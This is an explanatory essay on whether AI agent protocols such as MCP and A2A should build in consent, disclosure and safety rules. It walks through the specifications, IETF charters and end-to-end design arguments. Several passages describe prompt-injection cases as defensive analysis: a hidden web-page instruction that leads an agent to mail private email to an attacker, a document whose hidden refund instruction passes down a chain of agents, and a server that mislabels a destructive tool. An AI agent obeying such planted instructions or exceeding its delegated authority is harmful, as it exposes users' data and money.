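# Should interoperability standards for AI agents encode values or stay neutral?

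## What an agent protocol is and how a value can enter one

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out tasks for a person, such as looking things up, filling in forms and making bookings. Nearly all of these tasks require it to exchange messages with software that somebody else runs. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for those messages. The AI company Anthropic introduced the most widely used one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and Google followed with Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), MCP connects AI applications to the tools and data they use, while A2A handles communication between independent agents.

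People who build and study these protocols disagree about how much the rules should require. Some want a neutral protocol, which carries messages but sets no rules on consent, disclosure or safety. Others want embedded safeguards, meaning that the protocol itself requires protections in these areas. A third group would standardise the technical means of expressing a choice and leave the choice itself to companies, users and law. All three positions concern only the small part of an agent's conduct that a protocol touches.

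### What a protocol fixes

Email's transfer protocol, for example, specifies how one mail server passes a message to another, including which commands they exchange, where the recipient's address goes, and what error comes back when the mailbox doesn't exist. It leaves it to the makers of mail programs to decide whether to warn readers about suspicious attachments.

Agent protocols make the same division. They specify the names and structure of messages, the order in which messages may be sent, and the errors returned when something goes wrong. How the model picks its next step, what the user sees, and what a company does with the data it receives depend on the software at each end.

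*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), a comparison of agent protocols with those of the early internet, notes that third parties write the actual software and can deviate even from what a protocol specifies. They follow the specification mostly because of network effects, since a developer who departs from the common format can no longer connect with those who still use it. A specification that becomes the norm this way, without a formal body's approval, is a de facto standard. MCP already looks like one. The release post for its current version reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

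This matters for values because a developer who gets a message format wrong finds out within minutes, when nothing works, but one who leaves out a confirmation screen may never hear about it.

### Booking a hotel room over MCP

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the AI model, shows the user what the model is doing and sends the model's requests. The host contains one connector, called a client, for each outside program it deals with. These outside programs, called servers, offer tools. A server may be a remote company's system or a small program on the user's own laptop. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements. The host also keeps the full conversation, so that each server receives only the context it needs.

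Suppose a user tells an agent to book a refundable hotel room for Friday night, for at most $400. The client sends the hotel's server a request named `tools/list`. Back comes a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The host passes the list to the model. The model chooses a search tool, the server returns some rooms, and the model settles on one at $372. It then composes a tool call, a structured request that an outside program perform an action or return data, and the client sends it:

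```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_room",
    "arguments": {
      "offer": "double-0417",
      "nights": 1,
      "total_usd": 372,      <-- SAFETY CHECK: within the user's limit?
      "refundable": true     <-- SAFETY CHECK: do the hotel's terms agree?
    },
    "_meta": {
      "protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "clientInfo": { "name": "TripHelper", "version": "1.0" }
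                             <-- DISCLOSURE: an AI agent, acting for the guest
                             <-- CONSENT: who approved this room, at what price
    }
  }
}
```

The hotel and TripHelper are fictitious, and the arrows mark where a safeguard could go. The rest follows the July 2026 format, with some routine details omitted. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* shows a complete call of the same form.

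The first example is consent, a person's permission for an agent to take an action or share data on their behalf. This message doesn't record whether the user saw the room and agreed to it. The host may have shown a confirmation screen before sending the message, but what the hotel receives doesn't show that. The message could include a statement of approval, or the hotel could ask for approval itself. A server may answer a tool call with a question, in a result of the type `input_required`. The client then asks the user and sends the call again with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, according to a comment from its head of product in the Model Context Protocol release post.

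The `elicitation` entry in the message declares that the host can handle such questions, so a hotel that requires confirmation can turn away any client without it. The hotel still receives only an answer from the client's software, which may have been sent without a person pressing the button. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal post on the IETF's site about booking a restaurant, also raises the concern that standardising confirmations could cause prompt fatigue, where users approve whatever appears.

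As of its current version, MCP is stateless, which means that each request has to contain everything the server needs to process it. A server must not rely on earlier requests over the same connection to establish who is calling or what the client can do. An approval the user gave two messages ago therefore does not carry over automatically. If the hotel needs to see it, the booking call has to include it or point to it.

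Disclosure means telling the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent, and for whom the agent acts. The `clientInfo` entry comes closest, but it gives only the name and version of a piece of software, so the hotel cannot tell from it whether TripHelper is an agent or an ordinary travel website. The login can help identify whom the agent acts for. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026), a draft by two engineers that has no official standing, describes two arrangements. In one, the agent's company connects through its own business account, so the hotel may see the travel company but nothing about the guest. In the other, the guest has an account with the hotel and grants the agent a token, a digital credential that lets it act in that account. The token identifies the guest and shows that the guest gave the agent access, but not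 that the guest wanted this room at this price.

The $400 limit is deliberately left out of the message, because a hotel that knew a buyer's limit would have a reason to charge that much. The safety check, which compares $372 with $400, therefore fits most naturally in the host, where the hotel cannot see whether it took place. An employer with many agents might prefer to run the check at a gateway, a checkpoint between its own network and the outside. MCP now requires clients on web connections to copy the tool's name into a header, a label outside the body of the message, so that a gateway can stop `book_room` without reading the body. A server can mark the price to be copied into a header too.

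### Handing the job to another agent over A2A

If the hotel runs its own agent, the user's agent can delegate the whole job to it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes the objects that the protocol standardises. An agent card is a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's name and abilities, the address for requests and the kind of login it requires. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is the unit of work, with an identification number and a state, and its output is called an artifact.

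In the hotel case, the user's agent would read the hotel agent's card and send it a message describing the room. The hotel's agent would reply with a task in the state "working". The task might later reach "completed" or "failed", or pause at "input required" while the hotel's agent waits for an answer. That pause is one obvious place for the user's approval. Sending a message to a task that has already finished produces a named error. Since version 1.0 (March 2026), the agent card can also carry a cryptographic signature, so that the reader can verify whose card it is. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists some of the places where A2A already runs, including Huawei phones, where it links the built-in assistant Celia to agents inside apps.

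One goal of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is for agents to cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. This makes cooperation between competitors possible. But it also means that what the hotel's agent does with the guest's data happens inside that agent, so the protocol has no message to which a rule about it could apply.

Neither protocol covers the conversation between the user and the user's own agent. Rosenberg and Jennings count it as a separate class of protocol and see no apparent need for new standards there, because chat, voice and text messaging already handle it. They may well be right as a matter of engineering, but this conversation is where a person normally gives consent. Nobody proposes to standardise it, and the consent reaches the hotel only if some software translates it into a message.

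### Who writes standards, and in what words

Companies wrote both MCP and A2A, and both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation. Most of the older protocols they are built on came instead from standards bodies, which exist to write and publish technical standards.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains most of the protocols that move data across the internet. Its participants write standards in working groups, each limited by a written charter. They aim for "rough consensus and running code", a 1992 phrase that Bucknall and colleagues quote. Governments have no formal role. The IETF publishes the finished documents in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs).

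The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does comparable work for web pages and browsers, including the interface through which a page requests a user's location. Its members are companies, universities and other organisations. Their representatives sit in chartered working groups alongside invited experts. A W3C specification goes through public drafts and reviews, including reviews for privacy and security, and the group has to show working implementations before the W3C publishes it as a Recommendation.

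Protocol writers use standard keywords to show how binding a statement is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, published by the IETF in 1997 as RFC 2119, defines them. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be good reasons to do otherwise in a particular case, but that the developer ought to weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something optional. A normative requirement is a statement that software has to satisfy to conform to a standard, as opposed to advice or explanation.

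For twenty years, readers could argue over whether a lowercase "must" carried the meaning defined in RFC 2119. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), published as RFC 8174, settled that only the capitalised forms do. This rule bears directly on user consent in the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's overview adopts the rule, then says in lower case that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Under the rule, that sentence lacks the force of a MUST, and a developer could reasonably doubt whether a host that skips this step breaches the specification.

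### The degrees by which a standard can carry a value

Capitalized words are only one of several ways a value such as "a person should approve purchases" can enter a standard, and these ways differ a good deal in what they achieve.

A standard does the least when it leaves a matter unspecified. Ghumare points out that A2A does not specify which tools a remote agent calls inside its own process. The hotel's agent could pass the guest's name to an advertising broker, and every A2A message would still be valid.

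A protocol can go a step beyond silence and give advice, usually in a section on security or privacy considerations. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises in such a section that clients SHOULD prompt the user for confirmation on sensitive operations. A host that books the room without a prompt goes against this advice, but it may still conform to the specification if its developers had a reason.

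The value can also be an optional field in the message, like the software name in the hotel call. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says clients should normally include the name, but a request without it is valid. The sender supplies the name, the protocol does not verify it, and the same document warns developers against relying on it for security decisions. A field that states a wish or a fact and that the receiver may ignore is a voluntary signal. If MCP had an optional field for "the user approved this", the hotel could learn something from its presence but almost nothing from its absence, since many honest developers would not yet have added it.

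A mandatory field gives the server grounds to refuse a request that lacks it. MCP already works this way for technical matters. A request that omits the protocol version or the client's capabilities is malformed, and the server MUST reject it with a set error code. This requirement is checkable, meaning that the other party can detect a breach from the messages and respond by refusing. A mandatory approval field would also be checkable, but only for whether the field is present, so a lazy developer could pass the check by writing "approved" into every message.

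A standard can instead require a behaviour. MCP clients MUST treat a server's annotations, its own labels for how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless the client trusts the server. For the hotel booking, the equivalent would be a rule that the host MUST show the price and wait for the user's answer. As written, this rule goes further than a mandatory field because it concerns what happens to the user. But the hotel cannot see the host's screen, so compliance depends on the host's developers, or on somebody outside the exchange with the power to inspect their product. The degrees therefore cannot be ranked simply from weak to strong.

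A protocol can also require that a message be rejected unless it comes with proof. Browsers have long done this with secure websites, showing a warning page instead of connecting when a site's certificate fails verification. The closest rule in the July version of MCP covers logging in. The client receives a one-time code from an authorization server, the service that issues credentials, and must validate which server the reply came from before redeeming the code. According to the Model Context Protocol release post, this fixes a flaw that let one authorization server be mistaken for another. A similar rule for the booking might have the hotel reject any call without an approval signed by the user's own device. A developer could no longer satisfy the rule by typing "approved", but every host would need a way to produce such signatures, and every hotel would need a way to verify them.

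Finally, a standards body can refuse to standardise a feature. An IETF working group on AI preferences is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI companies may train on their material. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, notes that the group does not try to enforce these preferences or determine whether AI systems have respected them. It also does not authenticate the programs that collect the material; a second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, has taken up cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites. These refusals divide up the work, but the IETF has also refused on principle. In 2000 it declined to consider requirements for wiretapping in its standards. A protocol's messages look the same whether the standards body refused a feature or never considered it, but a refusal leaves a written decision that anyone who later wants the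 feature has to argue against.

People can choose a different degree for each safeguard. In the hotel booking, a person could want a mandatory field for disclosure, signed proof for the payment, only advice about the confirmation screen, and nothing about price limits. That person would be hard to place on either side of a debate about "values" and "neutrality", and might choose differently depending on whether an AI company, an industry foundation or the IETF wrote the protocol. The question is therefore which degree agent protocols should use for each safeguard, and who should write the protocols.

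## What today's agent protocols say about consent, disclosure and safety

### Consent in the text of MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Specification*, in the revision of November 2025, states on its front page that users must understand and agree to every operation. Hosts must get consent before they call a tool, expose a user's data to a server or pass that data on. Each "must" is in lower case, so none binds a developer. The *Specification* then admits that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The only capitalised keyword in the passage is in the recommendation that follows, which says developers SHOULD build "robust consent and authorization flows" into their applications.

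A host that books a hotel room without asking its user may still comply with this advice. The SHOULD covers having a consent flow but not how often it has to run, so a single "allow all tools" button at installation might satisfy it.

The tools page of the Model Context Protocol, in the revision of 28 July 2026, instead says that there SHOULD always be a human "with the ability to deny tool invocations". A stop button gives a person that ability even if the host never asks them anything. The page recommends confirmation prompts for "operations" in one place and for "sensitive operations" in another, but doesn't define which operations are sensitive. It also recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server, so that a manipulated model can't quietly pass on private data.

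MCP gives no reason for leaving the consent rule in lower case. One possible reason is that a protocol shouldn't demand what no message can prove, but MCP does this elsewhere. No server can see whether a client obeys the MUST about distrusting a tool's annotations, for example. MCP could have capitalised the consent rule too, as a duty to which an auditor or a customer might hold a host. Perhaps its writers wanted to leave room for agents that run unattended, where approval of every call would defeat the purpose, or perhaps they gave the capitals little thought.

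The July revision probably did not change this. Its draft on the Model Context Protocol site in June kept the consent sentences and the admission, still in lower case.

### Logging in, and saying who is calling

Most of MCP's binding language about access concerns logging in. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the login mechanism OPTIONAL, so a hotel can run a server that requires no login. If a hotel's web server does support the mechanism, it SHOULD, rather than MUST, conform to the authorization text, although many of the individual rules in that text use MUST.

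In a typical login, the client first sends a request without a token. The hotel's server rejects the request and directs the client to an authorization server. The client opens a browser window there, and the guest logs in and approves access. The client then receives a token, which it has to send with every later request. The hotel's server MUST check that the authorization server issued the token for this hotel, and MUST return an error if the token is invalid or expired.

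Tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. If a booking needs a permission that the token lacks, the hotel's server SHOULD refuse and name the missing scope. A client acting for a user SHOULD then request a broader token, which normally brings the guest back to the approval screen. This is the closest MCP comes to letting a server require consent.

A user who authorizes a client under MCP consents to a kind of action. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for agents, describes the resulting token as tying together one client, one user's consent and a set of scopes on a single server. The server executes a tool call if the token is valid. The specification doesn't cover what the approval screen shows. MCP recommends against using this authorization process for a server program on the user's own laptop, which gets its credentials from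 the computer instead.

The only disclosure in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an optional, unverified software name. The protocol's overview recommends that neither side change its behaviour based on that name. A hotel that used the field to quote agents a different rate would go against that advice.

### Labels that a client has to distrust

A server can attach annotations to its tools that mark them as read-only or destructive. A host could use these to decide when to interrupt the user, for example by letting a room search run freely but stopping before a cancellation. But a malicious server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so hosts have to disregard annotations from unfamiliar servers, even though that is where they would help most.

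Accurate labels on individual tools would still miss much of the danger. In a March 2026 post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. Suppose one tool reads private email, another reads web pages that a stranger may have written, and a third can send data out. Although each tool is ordinary alone, the combination lets a hidden instruction on a web page make the agent mail the user's correspondence to an attacker. The post cites a suggestion from a reader of Simon Willison's newsletter that tools carry labels for these three properties and that the host never allow all three in one run contaminated by untrusted content.

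The host would have to enforce that rule, again relying on labels that servers supply. The Model Context Protocol group working on annotations has a draft for "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", but it still lists how annotations relate to human-in-the-loop requirements as an open question.

### What the July revision left to developers

Before July 2026, an MCP connection began with a handshake and could then run as a session, which let a server keep information from earlier calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both as removed. A server that needs to keep such information now creates a handle, a piece of text such as `bsk_a1b2c3` that stands for a shopping basket or a half-finished reservation. The model passes the handle back with each later call.

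The protocol treats a handle as ordinary text, so none of its rules govern who may use it. If one guest's agent gets another guest's reservation handle, it may be able to change that reservation unless the hotel's code checks the handle against the caller's login on every call. MCP recommends this check in a passage marked non-normative. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, warns developers more firmly that a cart number from one user should never work for another, and that they can no longer fall back on a session timeout.

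The security company Akamai overstated the change when it wrote, before the release, that the revision shifts responsibility for critical security boundaries "entirely" to developers. The same revision requires clients to tie their stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them, and Akamai itself credits the new design with ending session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers. SecurityWeek was more careful, reporting that the protocol is not becoming more vulnerable but that the servers built on it have more places to attack. Akamai has a commercial interest because it sells protection for such servers, but the point about handles doesn't depend on its claims.

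One consent principle also appears to have been dropped, because the feature it governed is being phased out. Under that feature, called sampling, a server could ask the host's AI model to generate text. The November principles said that users must approve any such request and should control the prompt and what the server sees of the result. The June draft no longer contained this principle. The July revision deprecates sampling, keeps it working for at least twelve months, and suggests that servers call an AI provider directly instead. Once a server does so, its requests for text no longer pass through the host as MCP messages that the user could approve.

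The same revision affects a proposal for adding consent to MCP, where consent means an agent's acceptance of a server's terms of use. *Anumati*, a paper from April 2026, noted that MCP had no mechanism for this and proposed one. The server would announce in the handshake that it has a usage policy, give a digital fingerprint of the document and mark acceptance as required. Individual tools would point to the clauses that apply to them. Now that the handshake is gone, the announcement would most naturally move to `server/discover`, a new request that lets a client learn a server's capabilities. Clients don't have to make that request, so an agent could call a tool without ever seeing the terms.

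### Does MCP lack security requirements?

The November 2025 authorization specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contains dozens of requirements marked "MUST", including that servers accept only tokens valid for their own resources. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in June, asserts that MCP "does not define normative security requirements". This is wrong as worded, since the November 2025 specification was current when Syed wrote.

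The capital letters could explain the mistake. Syed adopts the capitals-only rule for the draft's own requirements, and someone who applied it to the security passage on the front page, without reading further, would find no MUST there. This is a guess, because the draft doesn't give this reason for its claim.

It is more accurate to say that MCP has security requirements, but the ones about tools are so general that a developer can hardly tell when they have met them. One of Syed's six classes of vulnerability is servers that answer tool calls without checking who is calling. MCP's tools page requires servers to "implement proper access controls", but authorization is optional in MCP, and it is unclear what "proper" requires of a server with no login. Another class is servers that fetch any web address a caller supplies, which lets an attacker steer them to a company's internal systems.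 MCP's nearest rule is that servers MUST validate all tool inputs.

Syed offers specific replacements, such as checking the numerical address when a connection is made. The evidence that these are needed is mainly public bug reports about particular servers, including one in MCP's own collection of example servers. Syed tested the accompanying scanner on servers built to be faulty and leaves production systems to future work. One proposed rule, that servers MUST NOT process tool calls before the handshake completes, became obsolete within two months because the protocol dropped the handshake.

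### Where an A2A task can pause

Most of A2A's safety provisions are in the agent card. The card lists the kinds of login the agent accepts, called security schemes, which are standard on the web, such as a secret key, an OAuth token or a certificate on each side. The calling agent reads the card, gets suitable credentials separately and sends them with its requests.

A task can pause at "input required", where the hotel's agent could ask about the price. It can also pause at "authorization required", which the agent uses when it needs further authority, for example to spend points from the guest's loyalty account. The credential normally travels outside the A2A messages.

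A2A doesn't require a person to respond in either state, so the hotel's agent, like an MCP server, can't tell who answered. The hotel's agent also decides whether to pause at all. If it goes straight from "working" to "completed", the guest has no grounds for complaint under A2A.

A2A does somewhat better than MCP on disclosure, but only for the agent being called. Its card shows the caller that it is an agent and who provides it, and a signature can support this. The caller doesn't have to present a card of its own, so the hotel's agent learns about the guest's side mainly through the login.

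### A working group without an agreed scope

The IETF has been considering what it should add to these two protocols. On 23 July 2026, in Vienna, it held a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting at which participants decide whether a subject merits a working group. The proposed group, agentproto, would work on agent communication. Engineers from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba argued for a layer beneath MCP and A2A that would keep track of long interactions among several parties. A traveller could then, for example, cancel a hotel and keep the flight.

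The draft charter put agents' behaviour and "behavioral security" out of scope and kept user confirmation at the protocol level in scope. Under this charter, a working group could define how a request for the guest's approval travels between agents, but not what makes an agent behave well once it has an answer.

IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records eight shows of hands. The minutes are a draft that a co-chair compiled from human notes with an AI tool, and the votes are not binding. Participants favoured forming a group with the charter by 154 to 51. But only 38 thought the initial scope was correct, while 124 did not and 40 had no opinion. Forty-two said they were willing to implement the resulting protocols, and 28 said they were not.

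One participant, Altanai Bisht, objected to excluding behavioural security entirely. Bisht argued that the protocol should carry audit signals where these could help an application detect misuse such as fake calls and synthetic media, but did not want the group to solve deepfakes.

It would be easy to read the vote on scope as support for Bisht, and the minutes don't bear that out. Most of the recorded complaints pointed elsewhere:

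- Brian Trammell wanted a smaller scope, limited to the few building blocks that agents really need.
- Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the part of the charter that described an overall framework. He also worried that nobody had shown that the authorization information could be passed around safely.
- Pamela Dingle listed matters that might be missing, including how to revoke an agent's access.
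- Several people complained that the charter left "agent" undefined.

Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, warned at the end against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete". People who wanted more in the charter and people who wanted less could both have answered no.

Other groups were supposed to handle some of what the charter omitted. Suresh Krishnan, another proponent, expected the OAuth working group to cover what an agent is authorized to do and how to communicate that policy. Naveed Ihsanullah saw a problem with this arrangement: login credentials expire, so auditors may be unable to establish months later who was responsible for an agent.

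It is unclear whether the IETF has since chartered the group. At the start of July, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page gave its status as "Not chartered yet". In October, another group's charter listed agentproto among the working groups it will coordinate with. This suggests that the IETF had formed the group or expected to, but it doesn't confirm approval or show whether the July exclusions survived.

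That other group is the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (DAWN, 2026). The IETF approved its charter on 22 October 2026. DAWN will standardise how a client finds an agent and learns the minimum public facts about it, such as its type, its address and the protocol it uses. The charter requires protection against tampering with this information. It excludes identity management and any evaluation of trust beyond secure exchange between the parties. A traveller's agent could therefore verify that a hotel agent's listing had not been altered, but DAWN would give it no way to check whether the hotel agent is honest.

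The charter excludes these topics only from DAWN's "initial phase" and allows a later charter to take them up. The exclusions are therefore weaker than the IETF's refusal to consider wiretapping, because they postpone a question on which the IETF has taken no position.

### What MCP and A2A cannot express

Two analyses from 2026 look for what is missing from the protocols. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether agents could use existing protocols to make group decisions under rules. They derived six requirements from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate standards. These are membership, deliberation, voting, the preservation of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail. They scored five protocols on their specifications as of June 2026, giving two points for each requirement a protocol fully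 supports, one for partial support and none for absence.

MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12. MCP's point came from a partial audit trail and A2A's from partial support for membership. No protocol scored above 2, and none had any support for human escalation.

These totals make the protocols look weaker on consent and safety than they are. Of the features scored, only human escalation and the audit trail bear much on either, and a protocol for calling a booking tool has little use for voting. The score for escalation is also strict. MCP lets a server ask the user a question mid-call, but Kang and Diponegoro count escalation as absent because MCP doesn't set conditions, such as low confidence, that would send a decision to a person. Yet by their own definition, a feature that meets part of a requirement earns a point. Their reasons for giving A2A zero don't mention its "input required" state.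 They acknowledge that partial scores involve judgement and that developers can build missing features on top of a protocol. MCP's single point rested partly on sessions, which the July revision removed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a book preprint from October, compares MCP and A2A feature by feature, without scores, and already treats MCP as stateless. It finds that neither protocol gives a server or agent a way to prove that it does what its description claims. It also finds that neither carries a person's consent, or the limits of an agent's authority, from one agent to the next. *Law at the Speed of AI* likewise finds that MCP does not readily address delegation from a person to an agent and then to another agent.

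The second absence matters more as the chain of agents gets longer. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an Indian office that handles citizens' complaints with several agents. A document attached to a complaint contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. One agent summarises the document and passes on the instruction as part of the summary. Nothing now marks it as text from an outsider, so the agent at the end of the chain issues the refund.

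They estimate the effect with a simple model. Let ε be the chance that a request at any one handoff exceeds the authority behind it. If nothing checks authority along the way, the chance that the final action is out of bounds after k handoffs is

```
P = 1 − (1 − ε)^k
```

With ε at 8%, this gives 8% after one handoff, 22.1% after three and 48.7% after eight. If each agent can pass on only authority it holds, and this check catches 95% of the excesses, the figure after eight handoffs falls to 3.16%. A further check on the final action that catches 90% of the rest lowers it to 0.32%.

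Darapaneni and colleagues chose all of these rates for illustration, so the model shows how errors compound, not how often real agents overstep their authority. It also treats the handoffs as independent, an assumption that would fail if an attacker controlled the first message. The model leaves out agents that stay within their authority but misunderstand the task. The researchers assume a separate rate for these misunderstandings, which reaches 34% after eight handoffs, and no check on authority reduces it.

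The proposed remedy is for whoever deploys the agents to wrap the protocol's messages in an envelope that records where an instruction came from and what authority it carries. Neither MCP nor A2A defines such an envelope, so two companies would have to agree on one before their agents could use it with each other.

The table sets the two protocols beside the two IETF charters.

| Text | Consent | Disclosure | Safety |
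|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 revision | SHOULD have a human able to deny tool calls; lower-case "must" for consent before any tool call (November 2025 text and June 2026 draft); optional login with approval by scope | Optional, unverified software name; no standard field for "AI agent" or for the person it serves | Clients MUST distrust annotations from untrusted servers; servers MUST validate inputs; only advice on checking handles |
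| A2A, version 1.0 | Tasks can pause for input or authorization; no rule that a person responds | Card describes the remote agent, with an optional signature; caller presents no card | Card declares the login required; no rule on the remote agent's internal tools or use of data |
| agentproto, draft charter of July 2026 | User confirmation at the protocol level in scope | Agents authenticate independently of the users they represent | Agent behaviour and "behavioral security" out of scope |
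| DAWN, approved charter of October 2026 | No provision | Minimum public facts about an agent, such as type and address | Integrity of discovery information in scope; trust evaluation out of scope for now |

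## The case for keeping protocols neutral

People who favour a neutral protocol would leave most of the gaps in that table open. Hosts and hotels could still ask for approval, but the shared message format wouldn't require it. Five arguments support this position, some of them decades older than AI agents. A person can accept one and reject the others.

### Leaving consent to the endpoints

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark asked which jobs a network should do itself and which it should leave to the programs at either end. Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A's disk may misread the file, software on either machine may garble it, the network may lose part of it, or one of the computers may crash halfway.

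Even if the network is perfect, the disks and the software can still fail. A careful program therefore has to read the finished copy back from B's disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and compare it with the original's. That comparison would also catch any errors an imperfect network introduced, so a perfect network saves some repeat attempts but doesn't make the final copy any more correct.

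Saltzer and colleagues generalised from this, arguing that a channel can't completely do a job that needs knowledge only its endpoints have. Doing part of the job in the channel can still improve performance, sometimes by a lot. If a network drops one message in a hundred, a file of *n* messages arrives whole with probability 0.99^*n*, which is 37% for 100 messages and under 1% for 500.

A partial safeguard can also mislead people. A network at MIT checked data on each hop between gateways, and programmers assumed that this protected the whole journey. But one gateway was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where nothing checked it. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

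The same reasoning applies to the hotel booking:

1. The guest has consented to the $372 room only if the guest saw the room, the price and the terms, and agreed to them.
2. The hotel can't see the host's screen, so any approval that reaches it over MCP is only a report from the host.
3. The host has to ask the guest properly whether or not MCP requires the report.
4. So a requirement in MCP adds work for every developer, including those whose agents only look up the weather, and it doesn't do the host's job.

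Another danger, suggested by the MIT gateway, is that a hotel that sees "approved" in every message might stop asking its own questions.

*Faramesh* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents execute, similarly places authorisation outside protocols such as MCP and A2A, because those protocols' role ends once the receiver accepts a message. According to the minutes of the IETF's July 2026 meeting, Mark Nottingham, a longtime chair of its web protocol group, asked why building a way to track the context of long interactions into the protocol would be better than managing it at the endpoints. The same question applies equally well to building consent into a protocol.

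One weakness of the argument is that it treats MCP as the channel. Saltzer and colleagues were writing about the network underneath the applications, whereas the host and the hotel's server write and read MCP messages themselves. In the paper's example of delivery receipts, the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed that each message had arrived, but applications had little use for that. They needed the program at the other end to reply "I did it," in a message whose format both sides had agreed on. The guest's approval is a message of this kind, so the end-to-end argument shows that the host has to produce it, but not that MCP should have no format for it.

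The host also has to receive some duties before it can carry them out. *Anumati* gives the example of an agent that must notify its user before using a service above a certain cost. A successful login confirms that the agent may call the service but doesn't communicate that duty.

A more serious objection is that the endpoint may not work for the user. Saltzer and colleagues warned that their argument is "not an absolute rule" and that designers have to identify the ends with care. In the file transfer, the goal at both ends is an intact copy. In the booking, the company behind the host may earn a commission from the hotel, and the person whose consent matters probably didn't write any of the software. When Nottingham asked his question, Richard Barnes and Brian Trammell replied that an "endpoint" here is the program people call an agent. Three months earlier, in *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’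 Story* (2026), Nottingham had explained why users should be wary of that program: "It claims to work for you; you have little assurance it does."

That is a good reason not to trust the endpoint, but a rule in MCP may not help, because a host can skip the question and still write "approved".

### One rule for many countries

An AI application in Seoul and a hotel in Lisbon can use the same protocol while subject to different laws. Suppose one country requires a person to confirm every purchase, and another lets people authorise an agent in advance to spend up to a limit. If the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required applications to show each price and wait for the user to approve it, it would rule out advance authorisation even in the country that allows it.

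In *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators* (2023), Nottingham rejects the idea that engineers need to implement the law in protocols. He points out that laws generally cover one territory and usually apply to how people use a standard, not to the standard itself. Two parties can each obey their own laws while using the same message format.

Some people also worry about who else would write their values into the standards. *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), from the US technology think tank ITIF, describes how authoritarian governments use the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to promote standards that infringe human rights, including standards for facial recognition and for inspecting the contents of internet traffic.

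Even a well-meant protocol feature can help a repressive government. Carpenter (2021) observed in *A paper*, a mailing-list post, that any security feature with a legitimate use also has criminal, military and repressive uses. For example, a field that names the person behind an agent would help a hotel stop fraud but would also help a police state list the hotel's guests.

Leaving a rule out of a standard also has worldwide effect, which weakens this argument. A country may require confirmation of every purchase, but a hotel there still can't tell from a standard MCP message whether a foreign guest confirmed anything. The omission benefits the countries and companies that want the fewest rules. ITIF's complaint also bears more on who should write a standard than on whether a standard may contain values, because ITIF blames the ITU's government membership and contrasts the agency with open,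 consensus-based standards bodies.

Differences between countries are a strong reason not to require one country's answer in a protocol, but a much weaker reason to oppose a field that could express several answers.

### Rules that nobody has to follow

IETF engineers often tell newcomers who expect somebody to enforce a standard that "there are no standards police." Nottingham (2024), in *There Are No Standards Police*, explains that nobody can penalise a developer for violating a requirement marked MUST, and that for every success like HTTP, the web's main protocol, hundreds of standards never caught on. He considers this healthy because the market tests each standard, so its writers don't have to get everything right in committee, and businesses and governments have less to gain from capturing the process.

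*The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards* (2026) argues that power lies mostly in building and deploying technology, and very little in standards themselves. It also argues that forcing companies to implement specifications that nobody has tried produces bad technology.

After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013, many participants in the group developing HTTP/2, a new version of HTTP, wanted it to require encryption. Lear (2013), an engineer at Cisco, warned on the group's mailing list that a mandate could slow adoption or teach people to ignore certificate warnings. Thousands of small devices had no simple way to obtain a certificate. Nottingham (2014), in *Strengthening HTTP*, also opposed the mandate, predicting that people would stay on the old version, invent rival protocols or find more damaging ways to subvert the existing ones. The developers of Firefox and Chrome said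 they would use HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections. A website that wanted those browsers to use the new version would have to encrypt its connections even if the standard did not require it.

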